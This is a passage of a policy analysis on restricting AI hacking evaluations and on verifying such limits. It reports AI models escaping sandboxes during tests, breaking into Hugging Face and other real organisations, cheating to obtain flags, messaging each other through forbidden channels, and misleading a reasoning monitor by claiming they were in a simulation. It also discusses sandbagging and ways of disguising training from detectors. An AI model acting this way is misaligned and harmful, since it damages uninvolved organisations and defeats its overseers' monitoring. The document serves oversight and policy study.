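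The Commission anticipated that developers might reuse transcripts. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100, since it needed them all to find the ten. Likewise, a developer that trains on the 50 successes from 1,000 hacking attempts must count the computation for all 1,000. If it discards the transcripts, it need not count any. Whether a test counts as training therefore depends on what the developer does afterwards, perhaps months later and with a different model.

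This is reasonable for an accounting rule, but under a ban, people need to know whether a test is legal before they run it. If a law forbade tests of hacking ability that leave a model's weights unchanged, a developer could evade it by making a tiny, useless update to the weights at the end of each run and calling the run training. Legislators could prevent this by extending the ban to every scored attempt at hacking, but they would then be regulating training as well.

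A rule could instead forbid only tests that change a model's weights, to stop researchers from creating more dangerous models. But testers could often get much the same result without changing the weights. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw in a benchmark's original tests. When other researchers gave it better tools and procedures, with no further training, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

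Researchers can also bring out hidden skills by changing a model's internal activity while it runs. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, adjusted one component of that activity to be close to its level when the model answered honestly. Across 11 models trained to hide their abilities, this recovered 94% to 101% of the missing performance, about as much as further training did. It needed only two to five pairs of examples. The right adjustment depends on how the model came to hide its skills, so the method may work less well on a model whose history is unknown. Still, a law that separated testing from training by whether the model's weights change would treat this method differently from training that had almost the same effect.

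Such a rule would also prohibit some valuable tests. OpenAI could not have trained gpt-oss to see what an attacker might train it to do, and investigators could not have trained a model on a single example to reveal skills it was hiding.

### Drawing the line at the developer's purpose

A law could instead regulate tests by their purpose, allowing runs meant to assess danger and restricting those meant to increase a dangerous skill. This distinction matches what most people care about, but developers often have both aims. Wallace and colleagues deliberately made a model more dangerous to decide whether releasing the original was safe. Prime Intellect says AutomationBench's makers used it to evaluate agents and to turn the evaluations into training environments.

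Outsiders would find it hard to check a developer's stated purpose for a run. When OpenAI described how its agents had broken into other companies' systems, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) at first wondered whether an early "training run" in the company's timeline was really an evaluation, but decided it was training because OpenAI's video mentioned a reward signal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later confirmed that agents first gained forbidden internet access during reinforcement learning in May and broke into Hugging Face during evaluations in July. OpenAI used the same system of isolated containers for both. A restriction on evaluations alone would have covered the July runs but not the May ones. Containment conditions avoid this problem because a government can apply them to any run in which a model attempts hacking tasks, whatever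 its purpose.

A rule about purpose could also penalise companies for defensive work. A software company that trains a model to find flaws in its own products is deliberately improving a dangerous skill, even if it fixes every flaw the model finds. Exempting such work would be open to the same abuse as an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions.

Regulators might do better to control what happens to the results. They could forbid evaluation staff from passing transcripts and test questions to the people who train models, and check the company's records for violations. This would stop direct reuse, but a training team can learn a lot from a brief summary. In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that their model trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They then had another model insert errors into existing procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot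 them. Because they could generate the training tasks automatically, they only needed to know where the model was weak. The Commission's guidelines do not count computation that improves models only through lessons people learn, and a law restricting those lessons would have to regulate conversations between colleagues.

### Drawing the line at the subject of the task

A subject-matter rule would restrict any automatic scoring of a named skill, such as writing attacks on software or making viruses more transmissible. It would apply to both training and testing, so nobody would need to distinguish the two. This is its main advantage over a rule based on weights or purpose.

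Developers could evade a restriction on tests by measuring something similar. Most of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues used look harmless. They cover subjects such as correcting a laboratory procedure or explaining an unexpected result, and the ordinary version of gpt-oss refused often on only one of the four tests. OpenAI nevertheless used them to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers can also elicit a dangerous capability without using questions on the forbidden subject. Le and colleagues used primary-school science questions to work out an adjustment to a model, and the adjustment also released hazardous knowledge that the model had been withholding.

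If legislators extended the rule to these substitutes, they would restrict much ordinary science and education. Zhuo and colleagues took their hacking challenges from an archive at Arizona State University that people in 145 countries use for security education. A biologist developing a vaccine also needs help with laboratory procedures.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to draw this kind of line, even for a company that can adjust it at any time. Its public model, Claude Fable 5.1, is allowed to look for flaws in source code, while classifiers block riskier hacking requests. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin, accepting that the classifiers will block some harmless work. When a classifier makes a mistake, a user loses one answer, and the company can correct the software within days. By contrast, a developer that misjudged a statute might face prosecution, and amending the statute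 could take years.

Legislators could avoid restricting most security research by banning only the automatic scoring of working attacks on named types of critical system, such as the control software of power stations. Developers could still train models to attack similar software that was not named, so the ban would mainly slow work on the most specialised attacks.

### What a developer could build without the score

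If a law stopped a developer from scoring its models on hacking, the developer could still train them on programming, debugging, mathematics and the published literature on computer security. It could also train them to imitate human solutions to hacking puzzles, since imitation doesn't require a grader. Zhuo and colleagues collected 8,361 such solutions from a public website. The developer could also keep improving its training methods on permitted subjects. Khatri and colleagues developed a training method on mathematics and found that it still worked when they added programming.

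General training can produce skills that nobody aimed for. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without this reduction, after training both to stop refusing requests. The two performed similarly on both general and biology tests. This is only one comparison, the models may have differed in other ways, and halving data is much milder than removing it. But the result suggests that a developer can't keep a model from learning biology simply by training it on somewhat less biology data.

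Skills can also spread from one setting to another. OpenAI trains some agents to work together through an official tool. It believes other agents generalised from this when they began leaving each other messages through channels they were not supposed to use. A law that listed forbidden skills would also not cover any skill nobody had thought of.

Practice on the specific task still matters. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* cites CAIBench, a large collection of security tests, whose makers found that knowing about security did not make a model able to attack or defend systems. The improvement that Zhuo and colleagues got from fewer than 500 transcripts is further evidence that such practice helps. A ban on scoring would deprive developers of this practice and of the measurements they use to identify which training methods work best for hacking.

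The ban would therefore most hinder someone trying to turn a modest model into a specialised hacking tool. It would hinder the largest developers less, because their models can acquire hacking skills from general training in programming and reasoning. Those developers would also be unable to measure the skills their models had gained, unless the law let someone else run the tests.

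## When the test itself causes harm

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI models had attacked real organisations or people during hacking tests. These incidents are the best evidence so far on whether the harm from testing justifies restricting it. Their causes differed, which matters for choosing a restriction. OpenAI's models got past the barriers around them, Anthropic's were connected to the internet by mistake, and AISI had deliberately given its models internet access.

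### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was using ExploitGym, the benchmark built on real software flaws, to measure its models' hacking ability and decide what safeguards they needed. As is usual in such tests, it had switched off the classifiers that its products use to block dangerous hacking requests. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage.

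OpenAI's version of the benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The benchmark's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. Models that could not find a solution got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. The models exchanged messages as they worked, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

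By 13 July the models had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to some internal data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Its staff linked the alert to the intrusion the next day, and the company disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw models using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A week later the models' activity crashed an internal service. The security team made repairs and hacking evaluations restarted on 7 July, but models were back on the internet the next day.

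Most of these details come from OpenAI, though the company let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate the models' behaviour. The investigators had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but the company invited them back twice, partly to give them a fuller set of transcripts (METR, 2026). Redwood Research still believes that the published findings leave out important information, because the two sides could not agree on how to describe it. The investigators also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

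### What Anthropic found in its records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six of those runs, or about one run in 23,500. In each incident, a model doing a capture-the-flag exercise broke into a real organisation's systems.

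A contractor called Irregular had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and neither company knew. In the most serious incident, which accounted for four of the six runs, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model's malicious code ran on 15 outside computers.

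Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The earliest incident dated from April, so some intrusions had gone undetected for months. They might have remained unknown if OpenAI had not disclosed its own breach. It is therefore hard to say how often tests harm outsiders, because a company that never searches its records won't find any incidents to report.

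In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found more runs with internet access that its earlier search had missed, and identified a fourth incident, from January. That brought the total to seven runs, all in environments built by the same contractor. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from training, and found nothing else as serious.

In July the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models said they were in a simulation. But it now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless in pursuing their task. To test this, researchers restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its transcript and added clearer signs that its targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it still attacked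 unless the evidence was unambiguous.

This weakens the case for treating the incidents as a simple configuration problem. As Anthropic says, closing the connection would have prevented all four, but the models' behaviour means that the next mistake in a test environment could also hurt someone.

### A government tester

AISI had the same trouble with a test it ran itself. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

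That rate is far higher than the one in Anthropic's review, but the two are hard to compare. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had set up some runs incorrectly, which led the model to conclude that it could not solve the task without exceeding its instructions. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm but admits that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

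The misbehaviour happened between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic had stopped its own hacking evaluations on 23 July, but AISI was still testing an Anthropic model with its safeguards off. When a developer stops testing its models, others who have them do not necessarily stop too.

### What each restriction would have changed

A ban on hacking evaluations would have prevented the attacks on Hugging Face, Anthropic's four incidents and AISI's, but not the related behaviour that OpenAI traced to training runs that began in May. Even a rule that covered every hacking task, in training as well as testing, would have missed some of that behaviour, because it occurred during unrelated tasks. On 8 May, a model in training tried to get forbidden internet access because it needed online files to complete a spreadsheet. Five days later, a model in another training run used someone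 else's Hugging Face credentials while looking for a missing file.

The behaviour in training probably also made the July breach more likely. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during one of the runs that produced the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded them. If a ban had still allowed such training, the company might have discovered the probing later, while using the model for ordinary work.

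A licence alone would have achieved little, because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, a government body set up to do this work, would all have been obvious candidates for one. A licensing authority could have helped if it had inspected test environments before granting permission. Inspecting Irregular's environments might have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. It would also have settled who was responsible for checking the connection, which Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about.

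Containment conditions fit Anthropic's and AISI's cases best. If either had cut off internet access and checked that it was off, its models could not have reached outsiders without breaking out, which none of them did. AISI says it will now justify each decision to allow internet access instead of allowing it by default. It already restricted connections more tightly in its other evaluations, so the change mainly affects hacking tests.

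OpenAI's case is harder because the company had already isolated its models. It would have nominally complied with a rule that only required a sandbox with no direct internet access. To prevent the breach, the rule would have had to require tests of the sandbox, several independent barriers, and monitoring that could stop a run. The supervised escape attempts that Anthropic now asks of outside testers are sensible, but a model that fails to escape in a short trial may still succeed in one of the thousands of runs that follow.

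Regulators could also restrict which tasks testers use. Anthropic now expects testers to confirm that every task has a solution, and OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks suggest why. But a task that no model has solved may still be solvable, and solving it may be the first sign of a new ability. If OpenAI had deleted all 198, it would have lost some of its best chances to learn that a model had become more dangerous. A better rule would require proof that a solution exists, such as one written by a human expert. This would reduce the danger but not remove it, since some of the models AISI tested misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

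A duty to stop, like the one in the new US policy on virus research, would probably have helped most at OpenAI. It could have applied in late May, when staff saw the forbidden internet access, and again on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Both times, staff had some evidence of the problem but did not recognise how serious it was. A legal duty with a clear trigger, such as any unauthorised connection, would have left less to their judgement.

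### Stopping and restarting

Both companies halted tests and some training. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July. By 25 July it had also stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives, and it isolated their weights in restricted storage. One copy of a related model remained in use until 29 July. Even lower-risk hacking evaluations could not resume automatically. OpenAI decides on each type of work separately and sets conditions for isolation, network access, prompts and monitoring. Separately, it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks.

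OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all evaluations and reinforcement learning where the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor sends severe alerts to staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied on 27 June and the alert had counted as severe, the staff on call would have had to pause the run.

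Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it first found transcripts suggesting that a model had reached the internet. It restarted its internal evaluations after a brief pause and its external ones after about a month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies*. It also paused the riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still on hold pending a manual review or better monitoring.

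During the pause, Anthropic introduced a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or signs of unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also checked recent internal evaluations and found other misconfigurations that models had exploited, though none had led to an attack on outside systems. These findings suggest that the contractor's mistake was not isolated.

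These pauses show that a large developer can suspend hacking evaluations for a month and continue to operate. They are weaker evidence about a permanent ban, because both companies knew they would be able to test again. The companies also chose their own conditions for restarting, which no regulator had to approve.

### Whether European law covers a test

The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service, though companies must still obey other EU laws during this work. According to the text published by the AI Act Explorer, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act uses that term for planned trials outside a laboratory, which companies run to gather data and check that a system meets the rules. A model that accidentally reaches another company's servers does not fit that description well.

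A separate exemption covers models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. OpenAI could try to claim it for its research model, but a regulator might object that the company was doing the research to build commercial products.

The Commission's AI Office nevertheless sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions include whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

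*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. If it finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

In Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put a model into service when the model escapes during development. An anonymous Commission official, also quoted there, accepts that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but says the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which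 has customers in Europe. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute supports the broader interpretation. He told MLex (2026) that the Act should not create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, thinks the Act should be enough to regulate the most capable models, but says the incidents may mean companies have to reduce risks before launch.

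Scannell's reading seems closer to the wording of the exclusion, but OpenAI's first public account, OpenAI (2026), complicates it by contrasting GPT-5.6 Sol with a "pre-release" model. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the company would find it harder to argue that all of the testing came before release. The Commission could also argue that the incidents revealed a failure to assess risks during internal research. That case would concern the company's precautions rather than whether a model had entered service by escaping. The companies may reply that the incidents took place before 2 August, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

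Under the Commission's interpretation, a company could run a poorly contained test without breaking the law, as long as no model got out and affected the EU, so the interpretation would not amount to a test restriction. Whether the company broke the law would depend partly on luck, including where the victims were. The Commission has asked whether the breaches affected organisations based in the EU, and Anthropic did not publicly name the three organisations when it disclosed its incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes. A clear rule on containment would apply before anyone was harmed, but the EU would probably have to amend the Act to introduce one.

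### Lawsuits and bills in the United States

American law does not specifically restrict these tests either, so the first attempts to hold companies responsible rely on older laws. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court over the Hugging Face breach. It alleges that the company violated California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny. The law mostly concerns people who knowingly access a computer without permission, so the court may have to decide whether that describes a company whose model broke in without being instructed to.

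The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. In October it reportedly demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about safety incidents. It is unclear how well consumer protection law applies to a test that harmed another business.

Responses in Congress include the AI Kill Switch Act and a bill on the security of AI agents from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican. A legal power to shut down a dangerous model depends on someone noticing the danger and deciding to act. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run in June without any new power, so requirements for monitoring and secure test environments would probably have done more to prevent the summer's incidents than a shutdown power.

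### Harm and knowledge

The known damage was limited. OpenAI says the breach did not affect its customers' data or its products, and AISI found no real-world harm from its own tests. But Hugging Face lost control of private code and credentials, and one of Anthropic's models deleted a real company's records. None of the victims had agreed to take part in an experiment, and the companies that caused the incidents learned the most from them.

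AISI had shown only that models could carry out long attacks on undefended practice networks. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face breach that models can also do this to real systems, and can find new ways to attack them without seeing their source code. Defenders could use this warning to prepare for criminals with similar models.

However, the warning came from the accident and owed little to the benchmark itself. Most of the agents in OpenAI's test had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they expected a stricter grader than the one OpenAI was using, so the extra effort did not raise their scores. The case for running the test was also weaker than usual, because companies run such tests mainly to choose safeguards for release, and OpenAI had no plans to release the research model. It still had reasons to know how dangerous the model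 was, such as deciding how to secure it internally, but it had no launch deadline that required testing before better monitoring was ready.

A contained test can now supply some of the same information. Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, and the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic could build this test only because it had learned from the incident what to look for; its pre-release checks had not warned of misbehaviour this serious. The models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might act differently against real targets.

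Both companies argue the safeguards on their released models would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI found in early experiments that its product's standard instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside a task's scope. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic reports the classifiers on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth.

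This is reassuring about ordinary customers, but it does less to justify the tests, because the companies had switched safeguards off to run them. Tom Kellermann of the security company TrendAI told Nextgov/FCW, in a statement that Defense One (2026) also carried, that a developer that does this is "not creating a sandbox" but "inviting systemic risk". His criticism is fair if the developer removes every protection at once. A hacking evaluation has to turn off a classifier that refuses hacking tasks, but it can keep a monitor that only stops the model from leaving the test area. OpenAI could have left its monitoring on in July and still measured what it wanted to.

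When Anthropic applied its new monitors to the old transcripts, those that block actions during a run caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. A containment rule that required only this kind of review would have failed in one of the most serious cases. Regulators would do better to require a check on network traffic as well, since a connection to an outside server is visible whatever the model writes about it.

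## What verifying a restriction on AI testing would involve

Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away, but a hacking test on an AI model leaves no comparable trace outside the data centre. Anyone checking a restriction would have to find a small amount of computation among a lot of similar work, or rely on logs, network records and people. How well this could work depends heavily on what the restriction forbids.

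### How much computation a test takes

Consider a developer that runs a model on 898 hacking tasks, the number in OpenAI's version of the ExploitGym benchmark. Suppose the model uses 100 billion of its weights for each token, makes ten attempts at each task, and reads or writes a million tokens per attempt. Running a language model takes about two operations per active weight for each token, or 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP here, so the whole series takes:

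898 tasks × 10 attempts × 10<sup>6</sup> tokens × 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP ≈ 1.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

The estimate leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which can add a lot in long attempts. Even so, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is about 56,000 times larger than the estimate.

Nvidia's A100 chip performs at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). At that speed the series would take about 1,600 chip-hours. Chips that generate text usually run well below their maximum speed, so 10% of the maximum is a safer assumption. That gives 16,000 chip-hours, or 16 hours on 1,000 chips. The newer H100 is about three times as fast and would need roughly 5,000 chip-hours at 10% of its maximum.

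The draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues limits FLOP only for training, and it leaves runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP unsupervised. This series of tests would use less than a fifth of that amount. The draft also lets anyone keep 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. Those chips would have cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could finish the series in about 13 days at 10% of their maximum speed, as long as the model fitted in their memory.

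A single serious trial can be even smaller. Five attempts at one of AISI's practice networks, each using the full 100 million tokens, would take about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP with the same model.

Most research on verification concerns activity on a much larger scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules on work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Even 1,000 chips running for two months amount to 1.4 million chip-hours, nearly 300 times what the series of hacking tests would need on H100s. The paper warns that small-scale use could fall within the margins of error of power meters and similar sensors, and so go undetected.

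### Telling training from inference

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass the model processes text, in the backward pass the software works out how to change each weight, and in the optimiser update it makes those changes. Inference needs only the forward pass. A hacking test is inference, so a chip running one does the same kind of calculation as it does when the model helps a customer repair a website.

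Researchers have made quick progress in recognising training from chips' power use. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computing. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. The optimiser update was the easiest phase to recognise, because it produces a brief, deep dip in power.

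Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. After they trained the software on the other disguises, it detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed small weight updates with long stretches of real inference. The software detected it only 48% to 88% of the time until they added a rule to detect the dip.

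*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a method for identifying training from readings that chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. The method was 98.2% accurate across nine types of chip, but its accuracy fell to 43% against the disguise that was hardest to detect. An operator who controls the chips could falsify these readings, so the method would need tamper-resistant hardware.

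A meter on the supply to a whole data centre would be easier to install and protect. Large training runs alternate between heavy computation and communication about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks this rhythm in the power supply. The software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, but only in simulated data. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but in no more than 13% of runs observed for a day.

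All this work assumes that inference is harmless. The assumption is clearest in Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, which tests an approach from an earlier survey by Scher and Thiergart. An inspector records the pattern of current that a chip draws during permitted work, then flags any later pattern that looks different. On one H200 running a small model, this method caught at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including disguised training. But the permitted work was inference and idling, and a hacking test is also inference, so this kind of monitor would probably not flag one.

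An inspector could try to record separate patterns for permitted and forbidden inference. Kimpson notes that it is uncertain how finely this can distinguish workloads. An agent attacking a practice network and an agent fixing a bug both generate text, run a command, wait for the result and generate more text.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that even the boundary between training and inference may become less reliable as developers get more out of running models for longer. It also finds that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive plan for governing inference compute.

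### What a power meter leaves unexplained

An inspector could instead ask whether a site did more computation than it declared, whatever the purpose. Kimpson, Baker and Graham derive a limit for this from the site's total energy use:

hidden operations ≤ [(r<sub>high</sub> − r<sub>low</sub>) × declared operations + E] / r<sub>hidden</sub>

Here r<sub>high</sub> and r<sub>low</sub> are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly use, E is the uncertainty about how much energy goes to cooling and other overheads, and r<sub>hidden</sub> is the least energy that a hidden operation could use. A cheat would do the declared work as efficiently as possible and use the energy saved for hidden work. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

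Measurements on A100s gave a worst-case limit on hidden work of 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work may use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. This limit is cautious, but a schedule designed to cheat still hid at least 0.41 of capacity. With the strictest additional checks, Kimpson and colleagues reduced the limit to 0.059.

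If the same fraction, 0.059, applied to a site with 1,000 A100s, the operator could hide about 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in a day, nearly enough for all 8,980 attempts in the example. Power meters could therefore help enforce limits on large training runs, but they are close to useless for finding a forbidden test.

### Logs and repeated calculations

To recognise a hacking test, an inspector has to know what the model was asked to do. The most direct proposal is for AI chips to keep signed records of their own work. Baker and colleagues would use secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could record which model ran on which input and sign the record so that nobody could alter it later.

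Developers have already released a limited version of such certificates. AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have piloted a related technology, Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed calculation without showing each other their data. In principle, an inspector could use it to test a model without seeing the weights or showing the developer the questions.

These features are probably not secure enough to stop a determined government. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Engineers can't repair some flaws after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

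A signed record may also be false if someone has broken the chip's security, so inspectors would want to repeat some of the calculations on their own machines. Exact repetition is difficult because language models choose each token partly at random. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) had the operator and the inspector use the same random seed, and more than 98% of tokens matched. With 300 tokens, they could reliably detect when an operator had substituted a compressed copy of the model.

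The remaining mismatches come from rounding. An operator could use them to hide secret messages or extra requests processed alongside the declared ones. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that most of this uncertainty disappears if the operator records a few more facts, including the type of chip, the software versions, how the work is divided among chips, and how many requests are processed together. Cankaya then wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and predicts every bit of a small language model's calculations on several kinds of Nvidia chip. A few older software routines were still unpredictable.

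Cryptographers have another method, the zero-knowledge proof, which would convince an inspector that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, but it is still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days to produce the proof for one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, after 23 days of preparation.

Repeating a calculation shows that a recorded request produced a recorded answer, but not that the log is complete, and someone still has to decide whether the request was part of a forbidden test. If the log is complete, random sampling could work quite well for detecting a large series of tests. Suppose a site handles ten million sessions in a month, including the 8,980 attempts from the example. An inspector who reads 1,000 sessions chosen at random has a 59% chance of finding at least one attempt, and reading 5,000 raises the chance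 to 99%. If the site instead ran a single trial with five attempts, reading 5,000 sessions would give only a 0.25% chance of finding any of them.

An inspector could find a test attempt and not recognise it. If 1% of the site's sessions were lawful security work, about 50 of those 5,000 sessions would be lawful security work and four or five would be test attempts, and some of the two kinds would look almost identical. The inspector would also be reading thousands of customers' private conversations. Baker and colleagues suggest doing such analysis on a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides guard and that lets out only a small amount of information, such as whether the site complied. Nobody has yet built one for this purpose.

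### Network records

Tests against live systems are easier for inspectors to look for because they have to send traffic out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device on the connection between a data centre and the outside world. The device would capture traffic for later checking in a way that both the operator and the inspector could trust. The design is only schematic, but the basic task is familiar because companies already log network traffic for their own security.

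A gateway could show that a supposedly isolated model had contacted an outside server. Such contact would be good evidence of a containment failure and might be enough to identify an attack in progress. The gateway would reveal little about a test inside a properly sealed sandbox, because such a test sends nothing out.

### Finding the chips and asking the staff

Inspectors can apply these methods only at sites they know about. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using supply records, mandatory reports, electricity use and inspections of suspicious sites. Governments would track new chips as they left the factory. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored sites. Scher and colleagues do not trust remote checks alone, partly because an owner could decline to install the software.

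The inspectors would mainly check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. They would also check medium-sized training runs for unfamiliar methods, which could be a sign of forbidden research. Under a ban on tests, inspectors would need to know what the models were doing, but they would not need to under the treaty because it allows people to run existing models.

Nuclear inspectors have struggled most with undeclared sites. Baker found that the early system for checking civilian nuclear programmes repeatedly missed secret facilities because its designers had concentrated on declared ones. Governments strengthened the system because Iraq had come close to building a bomb despite inspections. A secret site for AI tests could be much smaller than a uranium plant, since 16 chips would be enough for the example.

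Controlling a model's weights may be more practical than finding every small group of chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep the weights encrypted so that only monitored chips could decrypt and run them. This would need secure hardware that doesn't exist yet, and it couldn't work for models whose weights are already public.

People can reveal activity that technical monitoring misses. According to Wasil and colleagues, an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, and international inspectors then confirmed violations. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner than any of the technical methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists them with search warrants and reviews of training code among 28 possible ways to check limits on AI research, some of which are not ready to use.

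Baker and colleagues expect human sources to work best when a violation needs many accomplices. They are less suited to verifying limits on testing, because a handful of staff can run a hacking test and AI agents can do much of the work. Staff can also report only what they know, and several of the testers whose models attacked real systems in 2026 did not notice for weeks or months. Whistleblower protection would still be worth having, because it costs little and anyone planning a violation could never be sure that a colleague would keep quiet.

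### Access that companies already give

Some outsiders now work inside AI companies, which is closer to nuclear inspection than the usual short test before a release is. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the nonprofit METR had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work on a bank's premises. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published that November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

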